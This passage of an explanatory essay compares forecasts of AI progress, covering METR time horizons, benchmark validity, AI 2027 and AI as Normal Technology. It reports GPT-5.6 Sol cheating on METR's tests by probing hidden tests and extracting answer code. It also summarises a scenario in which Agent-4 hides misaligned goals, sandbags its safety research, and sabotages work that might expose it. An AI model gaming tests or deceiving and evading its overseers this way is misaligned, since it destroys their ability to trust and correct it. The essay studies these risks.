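Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be equally hard. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from the choice of tasks.

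The difference between 2027 and 2028 matters to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. It matters less to Anna and Bilal, the invented pair who disagreed about the chance of uncontrollable AI within ten years, because all three dates fall early in that period. To change Bilal's ranking, a sceptic would have to show that the trend will stop, or that a month of METR's tasks is very different from a month of work.

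### Half the tasks, and very few long ones

When the Mythos Preview result caused alarm online, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate was a low bar. He thinks the main problem with generative AI is unreliability, which a chart based on that rate does not address.

METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so a stricter standard mainly delays the date. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% one, a gap of a little over three doublings, or between ten months and almost two years at the speeds above. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Taken literally, the curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable because the curve fits badly at the short end. A hospital would need accurate information about that end, which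 METR's chart does not provide.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could learn which tasks were in the first group might rely on GPT-5 for those, even though its average success rate was poor.

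The objection that there are too few long tasks is harder to answer. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Correcting for noise in the times might shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this.

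*How to game the METR plot* points out that a model can lengthen its horizon by getting a few long tasks right, through luck or because its training happened to suit them. For example, in METR's March analysis, removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the nearly five-hour difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, so Opus 4.6 was probably just good at that kind of problem.

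In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also complains that METR timed a tiny and biased sample of people. METR describes them as skilled professionals, but agrees that its times are probably too long, because a contractor seeing a project for the first time is slower than someone who works on it every day. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

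Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that David Rein, a METR staff member, insisted METR was serious when it called its results very noisy. METR defends them by saying that its confidence intervals are wide enough to cover most reasonable alternative estimates. That is true, but people who share the chart usually share the point estimates without the intervals.

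### Three values for one model

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test, or using a forbidden method, instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that would reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

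| If METR treats cheating as | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Sol was slightly behind Opus 4.6 under the first rule, but under the last its time horizon had already passed a working month, more than half a year before the earliest date in the extrapolation. METR considers none of the three results robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of the other leading models, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend. This seems reasonable, but METR was using the trend to interpret a measurement that people would have liked to use to check the trend.

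Whether cheating on a benchmark should count as failure depends on what the result is used for. A company that wants working software should count it as failure. Someone assessing danger can't dismiss it so easily, because finding a hidden answer key takes skill, and a model that looks for one without being asked may do similar things outside a test.

### What a benchmark measures

The most serious objection to time horizons is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. Witkin draws much of his case from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgment. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. METR agrees that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it found that their performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as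 a whole instead of running automatic tests.

AI ethics researchers had made a more general version of this objection in 2021. Deborah Raji, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and two colleagues named their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, after a Sesame Street book. Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argued that AI researchers had made a similar mistake by treating ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as a test of vision in general, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, as a test of general language understanding, although no finite collection could represent either.

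Their complaint is about construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They wanted researchers to use benchmarks for specific tasks and to study errors as well as average scores. This advice holds however capable the models are. It also applies to sceptics, because a low score on a narrow test is no better evidence about general ability than a high one.

The problem has persisted since their paper. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, and many were meant to measure something without an agreed definition, such as reasoning. METR does better than most on both counts, because it publishes its uncertainty and defines a time horizon in terms of particular tasks. Its weak point is that it uses the time a task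 takes humans as a measure of difficulty, which METR itself calls a very imperfect proxy.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to tasks outside software, including self-driving and operating a computer, though the data were often less reliable. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. So Raji's criticism applies less to METR than to an investor who takes "12 hours" to mean 12 hours of any office job.

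Even a benchmark made from real work can give inaccurate scores. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and AI companies long used it to advertise their models' coding skills. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This is called contamination, and it makes scores too high. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores.

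By that count, at least 82 problems were faulty, or about 16% of the set. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, while one that had memorized the published solutions could have scored higher. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark, which both sides of the argument about AI progress had been quoting, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

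An earlier dispute was over whether new abilities could be predicted. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They gave many examples in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. This worried people in AI safety because dangerous abilities might also appear without warning. The scaling laws predicted only average error, so they did not help forecast such abilities.

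Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the sudden jumps often came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time will give a perfect answer about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). At 90% per token it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time, so gradual improvement on each token can produce a sudden jump in the score. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two ways of scoring, one of which required an exact match with the correct answer.

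This explains many of the jumps, but it is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests. Someone who needs the right answer to a sum, or the right steps for an attack on a network, can't use a result that is 70% correct, so for practical purposes the ability does arrive suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues offered a better chance of predicting it, provided that researchers measure the underlying quantity that improves smoothly.

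The same arithmetic may help explain why time horizons grow so fast. An agent that must get every step right, and succeeds at each one 99% of the time, has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Real agents are more complicated, partly because they can notice and repair mistakes. Under this simple model, an agent's 80% horizon should also be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it was only about a tenth.

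### Predictions that failed

Sceptics have often predicted that language models would be unable to do some specific thing, and most of those predictions have turned out wrong. Bender and Koller's prediction about simple sums failed within a year. The blogger Scott Alexander collects further examples in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose doubts he traces back to 2019. In 2022 both took part in a debate about questions that GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds one. Alexander expected larger models to avoid such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker noted that models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

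Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the quotations, so the letter isn't a fair sample of everything Pinker has predicted. But professional forecasters made the same mistake, and their errors are easier to measure. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the top score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

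The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. It asked AI experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events, to forecast AI performance on three benchmarks and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. In 2026 the institute said its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

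People who worry about AI have also underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated in a 2020 study that transformative AI was about thirty years away. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be less than 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, though she did not take the exact number literally.

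Alexander cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any benchmark, and infers that AI has something like general intelligence, which will keep rising. This finding is good evidence that benchmark scores rise together, but it cannot show that abilities no benchmark measures rise with them, which is the gap that concerned Raji and colleagues. The forecasters' errors are limited as evidence in the same way, because they were mostly about test scores.

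### Progress on tests and progress at work

The strongest evidence that the gains extend beyond tests comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, published in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in research. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

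Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The 1.9 figure also comes from an index of benchmark scores, so anyone who distrusts benchmarks has reason to distrust it too. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that extra productivity did not speed up progress on the index.

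In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's trend misleads people about real work. In Google's and OpenAI's data on their own employees' use of AI, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's trend with a broader index of benchmark scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

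Part of this gap comes from how human working time is measured. An employee who knows the company's code may finish a job in a tenth of the time one of METR's contractors would need. Correcting fully for that still leaves a factor of three or four. Even if the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would only delay each milestone by 15 to 32 months at METR's three growth rates.

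Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He says that OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A few months of data from one company can't settle whether real work follows the same trend a couple of years behind or a slower one, but the answer could change the mind of anyone whose sense of urgency comes from the chart. If the trend is the same, Bilal has little reason to relax. A slower trend would mean that the extrapolated dates apply to tests rather than real work, which would make Anna's low probability look more reasonable.

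METR has looked for a measure closer to real research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. By METR's rough estimate, each further 1% reduction cost about $2,500 of human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per attempt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest was a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

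Marcus has conceded a little. He calls Mythos Preview "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors" but sees no evidence that it is an important step towards broad superintelligence. Gebru and Bender have conceded less. In an essay for MIT Technology Review on what they call the summer's AI hype, they say that experts checked the mathematical breakthroughs companies announced in 2026 and found them less novel than they had looked. This criticism concerns particular claims and could be right even if METR's trend is too.

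On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

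A plausible reason for the difference is that developers can train a model on millions of coding and maths problems because a program can check the answers, but no program can check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. If training on checkable problems also improves judgment, this weakness should fade as models improve. If it doesn't, a model could reach a time horizon of one working month on METR's software tasks and still be unable to design a test that METR would want to use.

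## Two opposed forecasts, "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two forecasts from April 2025 disagree about, among other things, whether skill at coding will turn into research judgement. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI that automates coding leads by December 2027 to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

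Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. His co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton. They are hard to place in either camp because they worry more about inequality, discrimination and concentrated power than about AI taking over, but also propose defences against bioweapons and cyberattacks.

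### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

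| Milestone | Date in the scenario | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 | Time horizons grow faster and faster, and skill on METR's tasks carries over to real code |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 | Developers can train research judgement as well as coding |
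| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human one | November 2027 | Many better algorithms remain to be found, and a shortage of chips doesn't stall the search |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | Skill at AI research carries over to every other cognitive task |

The first step in AI 2027's forecast extends METR's trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete, called its time horizon. If each doubling keeps taking less time than the last, AI could succeed 80% of the time by March 2027 on tasks that take a skilled person years. AI 2027 treats the time horizon needed for a superhuman coder as uncertain and allows for a gap between METR's tasks and real work.

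"AI 2027" also assumes two technical advances. The first lets a model reason in long lists of numbers, which might carry a thousand times more information than words but would be hard for people to read. The second is a training cycle in which a model spends a lot of computation on a problem, developers train a new model to reach the best answers quickly, and the cycle repeats. This already worked for maths and code, where a program can check the answer. In the story, it also works for less clear-cut tasks because models have become good enough at judging the results.

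In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed by March 2027, yet its multiplier is only 4. Lifland told Lawfare that a superhuman coder would make research significantly more productive, but research also needs what AI 2027 calls taste, the ability to choose good questions and experiments. In January, OpenBrain's model nearly matches the top experts at engineering, but about three-quarters of the company's scientists still have better taste. OpenBrain closes this gap by having a thousand copies of the model work together on research problems and scoring the results. The models' failure to design useful tests for METR is a reason to doubt that this training would work.

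By September, 300,000 copies are thinking at about 50 times human speed. The multiplier reaches 50 and would be higher if experiments didn't have to wait for chips. But even a huge multiplier achieves little if there isn't much left to discover. "AI 2027" calculates that if human researchers would have reached the limits of the field in five to ten years, researchers working 100 times as fast would get there in 18 to 37 days.

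For the steps after the superhuman coder, "AI 2027" estimates how long people would need on their own and divides that by the speed-up from AI. Ten years of human work takes one year at ten times the speed. An error in the estimated speed-up therefore changes every later date, and "AI 2027" calls it plausible that events in 2027 could go up to five times slower or faster than in its scenario.

Superintelligence alone would not be a catastrophe, so the scenario needs further assumptions. OpenBrain can check its models' honesty only in a few narrow areas, and elsewhere its training rewards whatever looks honest. The September model, Agent-4, ends up with goals that conflict with the company's, and it sabotages research that might expose it. Employees find signs of this, but a Chinese rival is two months behind and the managers don't want to lose their lead. In October a committee of company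 and government representatives has to decide what to do, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* says that misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030.

At publication, the authors did not think it more likely than not that all this would happen by the end of 2027. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. They began with Kokotajlo's median date, which had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time they published, and kept 2027 because it was still his most likely single year. The most likely year and the median can be years apart. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative chance reaches 50% only at the end of 2030. Lifland's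 median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

### From a new method to a changed world

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes that people tend to group together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and workplaces, habits and laws change to fit. Narayanan uses coding as an example in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. Individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. Society will have adapted to the technology if people one day have software made to suit each of them.

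Most benchmarks measure only invention. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and a lawyer's job involves much more. Narayanan and Kapoor think each later stage has its own speed limit.

Products take time because developers often have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because the risk of crashes limited how much they could practice on the road. Firms also have unwritten knowledge that a model can't learn from the web, so developers may have to repeat this real-world learning in each industry.

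People also adopt products more slowly than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that this use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In the longer run, organisations have to change. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for productivity. Factory owners benefited only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

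Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool, built by the company Epic to detect sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

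This is good evidence about hospitals but weaker evidence about AI in general. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035, but argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that readers had misunderstood the word "normal" and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

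### Where the forecasts part

The two sides disagree less about capability than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and they think there are few real-world tasks at which AI will far outperform people with AI tools, the way it outperforms people at chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to experiments in which an AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

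The two sides also disagree about how soon AI capabilities will change the world, but the danger depends less on this than one might expect. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander answers the diffusion argument by noting that the scenario's decisive events happen inside data centres. OpenBrain can reach superintelligence without building a factory or satisfying a regulator. It may not even release its best models, so that it can use the chips for research. The scenario could therefore be accurate up to December 2027 even if other institutions adopted AI slowly and hospitals, for example, still used statistical methods from the 1990s.

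Diffusion theory is a weak objection to this, because an AI company that uses its own product for research has no customers to persuade and few old habits to change. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, mostly due to AI, suggests that adoption there has been quick. AI 2027 projected a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. These figures measure different things, so METR's estimate doesn't confirm the scenario, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI takes decades to change any workplace.

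Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast, because risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. In "AI 2027", however, Agent-4 is already deployed inside OpenBrain, where it handles the company's cybersecurity. The important question is whether OpenBrain could contain it.

### Whether ordinary safeguards would hold

Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as a two-step process. AI systems become more capable, and this capability gives them power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings. People who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. They want engineers to give each system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install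 circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. Other industries already use versions of these safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI only gradually. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its makers will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Deception makes such failures harder to catch early, since a system might behave well until it has enough power. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AI to test it.

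Agent-4 directly challenges this argument because it earns trust in exactly this way, by doing excellent work and recognising when it is being tested. The defenders' advantages still help to some extent. Older models monitoring Agent-4 find that its alignment research improves when someone adds random noise to its network, as if it had been holding back. The company then argues about whether this warning is strong enough to justify losing the race.

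The disagreement over containment is partly about how companies behave. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and took the lead, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and headed for closure. They admit that social media went differently, because particular harms are hard to trace to particular products and regulators were slow. OpenBrain's research looks more like social media, because it is hidden in a data centre, where an AI system that secretly does poor safety research is harder to see than a crash on a public street.

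### A verified slowdown or a more resilient society

Kokotajlo's policy proposals follow from the events in the scenario. If a two-month lead can decide the outcome, a company that stops alone lets its rival win, and if the important work happens in secret, outsiders won't know when to step in. The scenario made no recommendations, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors called for a deal between all major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose everything except their model weights, so that others can check what they are doing.

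Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean restricting powerful AI to a few organisations through licences, export controls or bans on openly released models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling. They also argue that if everyone depended on a few companies' models, one flaw would affect everyone.

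Some of the proposals in "AI as Normal Technology", such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whichever forecast is right. But the paper also favours openly released models because they spread power, and it concedes that they could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government can't satisfy both sides by compromising on open models.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) is Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary measures. In it, they separate their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse more clearly than before. They write that slow diffusion limits how fast AI can replace workers but doesn't hold back attackers, who have no organisation to reform. The risk of misuse, they argue, depends on whether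 AI helps attackers more than defenders.

They are fairly optimistic about this. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have made good use of these programs. They also want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which helps against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. But they expect a rough transition and think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

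"AI as Normal Technology" mainly objects that nonproliferation gains so little time, because openly released models are only months behind the best closed ones. It considers a few months hardly worth the loss of freedom. In "AI 2027", when algorithms are improving 50 times as fast as usual, two months produce more than eight years' worth of ordinary progress. The two sides could therefore agree on the exact length of the gap and still draw opposite conclusions about how much it matters.

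### What the authors agreed on

Everyone who wrote the two forecasts, except Alexander and Dean, published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk on 12 November 2025, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They still disagree about whether AI will radically transform the world within ten years, but their first point of agreement is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists.

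They also agree that AI may still be failing at routine tasks in 2029, even if it is as important to the economy as the internet. Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment as unsolved and don't want to rely on training alone for safety. They want companies to be transparent and submit to independent audits, and governments to develop the ability to track what companies are doing. They also say that AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that companies should not let AI improve itself unsupervised, which is how OpenBrain gets into trouble.

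The two sides agree on enough that a government could begin with audits and disclosure without first deciding who is right about 2027. Their agreement also makes the forecasts harder to test, because both sides expect the years before strong AGI to look much the same.

### How the forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. It later raised that estimate to about 75%. If all progress since publication ran at those speeds, the superhuman coder would arrive between about November 2027 and March 2028, and superintelligence between late 2028 and mid-2029.

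This calculation is too simple, though, because a grade for 2025 tests the part of the forecast that needed the fewest assumptions. "AI 2027" largely extends existing trends through 2025 and 2026, and its sharp acceleration begins only in 2027. In July 2025, a change to the model had already moved its median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder back by a year and a half, although the forecasters still treated 2027 as a serious possibility.

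Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the economy as evidence for their view. In Thompson's account, U.S. growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that had seemed vulnerable were growing. But *AI 2027* doesn't predict mass unemployment by this point either. In its scenario for late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others, and the worst turmoil is among junior software engineers. Ordinary employment figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in white-collar work, but they can't be used to tell whether AI research is about to speed up.

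Other experts give much later dates than Kokotajlo. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI, defined as AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had arrived before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute has said that its experts seem to underestimate progress.

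The definition matters a lot in such surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", to which forecasters gave a 95% chance by 2040. Parity required only that AI match people on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Someone could consider that very likely and still think AI would be unable to do most jobs in 2050.

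### People who offer no date

Bender and Hanna reject the idea that superintelligence is on its way, rather than just expecting it later than Kokotajlo does. Bender thinks the idea mostly serves to sell products. Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors deny any wish to hype AI, and he left OpenAI over safety concerns. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that someone can leave for that reason and still share most of the company's outlook.

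Moving the forecast from 2027 to 2035 would not answer Bender and Hanna, because they dispute that language models are a step towards such a machine at all. It also wouldn't change what they want done about the workers who label data or the people harmed by automated decisions. A review in Jotwell makes the related point that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on current harms such as deepfakes.

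The date superintelligence arrives matters to Kokotajlo, and not only because a later one gives people more time to live. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says he is much less pessimistic about superintelligence that arrives after 2030. It also says that nobody involved puts the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 95%.

Narayanan and Kapoor fall somewhere in between. They say that if AI is normal technology, discrimination, job losses and concentrated power become far more important than the catastrophic risks, so their priorities depend on a belief about AI. They also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. But their belief is about more than timing. In the invented example, Anna and Bilal assumed that money spent on preventing uncontrollable AI would always avert some harm. Narayanan and Kapoor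 think nonproliferation could make catastrophe more likely, by concentrating power and leaving society less prepared when the technology leaks. Moving them from Anna's 1% to Bilal's 50% wouldn't be enough to win their support for nonproliferation, because they would also need to be persuaded that it works.

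## A proposal not to build fully autonomous agents, and AI ethics since 2023

Narayanan and Kapoor want engineers to limit what each AI system can reach. In February 2025, two months before they published that advice, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, proposed a firmer limit. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked developers not to build fully autonomous agents at all.

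Margaret Mitchell helped write both the Stochastic Parrots paper and the 2023 reply to the pause letter. The reply treated "powerful digital minds" as a fantasy, but two years later she called for a halt of her own. The pause letter would have stopped the training of models above a certain power, while her proposal depends on who controls a system once it is running.

### Who controls each step

Mitchell and three colleagues define an AI agent as software that can make plans suited to its circumstances in an unpredictable environment. They prefer to speak of autonomy rather than agency, because philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown that AI systems have either. This lets them avoid most of the dispute over tools and agents. Their scale has five levels, and at each one they ask which decisions a person still makes. The clinic examples in the table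 are invented.

| Level | What the model decides | What it might do at a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Draft a letter for the receptionist to read |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | Sort messages into urgent and routine |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Book a patient into a free slot |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Rearrange a week of appointments when a dentist falls ill |
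| Fully autonomous agent | What code to write and run | Write and run its own program to move patient records |

At the fourth level, people still decide which functions exist, so a developer can read the list of tools and remove the one that sends files outside the clinic. At the fifth level, no complete list exists, because the system can write functions that its developers never thought of. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building systems at this level, which write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but accept that less autonomous ones can be worth their risks.

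### Fourteen values and a false alarm

To arrive at this limit, they collected statements about agents from research papers, product marketing, business surveys and news reports. They grouped the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust, and truthfulness. Then they considered how more autonomy would affect each one.

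Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. Even a chatbot with no tools can seem human enough for a lonely user to depend on it. Other risks grow with autonomy. A person can check a false statement from a simple processor, but a tool-calling system may use the wrong tool because of one, and a multi-step agent may base its next ten steps on it. For several values, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. An agent that manages a whole workflow saves time when it is accurate, but it may also put somebody out of work, and correcting a chain of its errors can take longer than doing the work by hand.

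Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety, because safety failures can affect human life and lead to further failures of privacy and security. People write guardrails for the actions they foresee, but an agent can combine individually harmless actions in harmful ways that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from AI safety about a machine that pursues a trivial goal regardless of the harm to people. An agent that works through a screen, with its user's passwords and credit card, can also do damage without setting off any alarm, because its actions look like the user's own.

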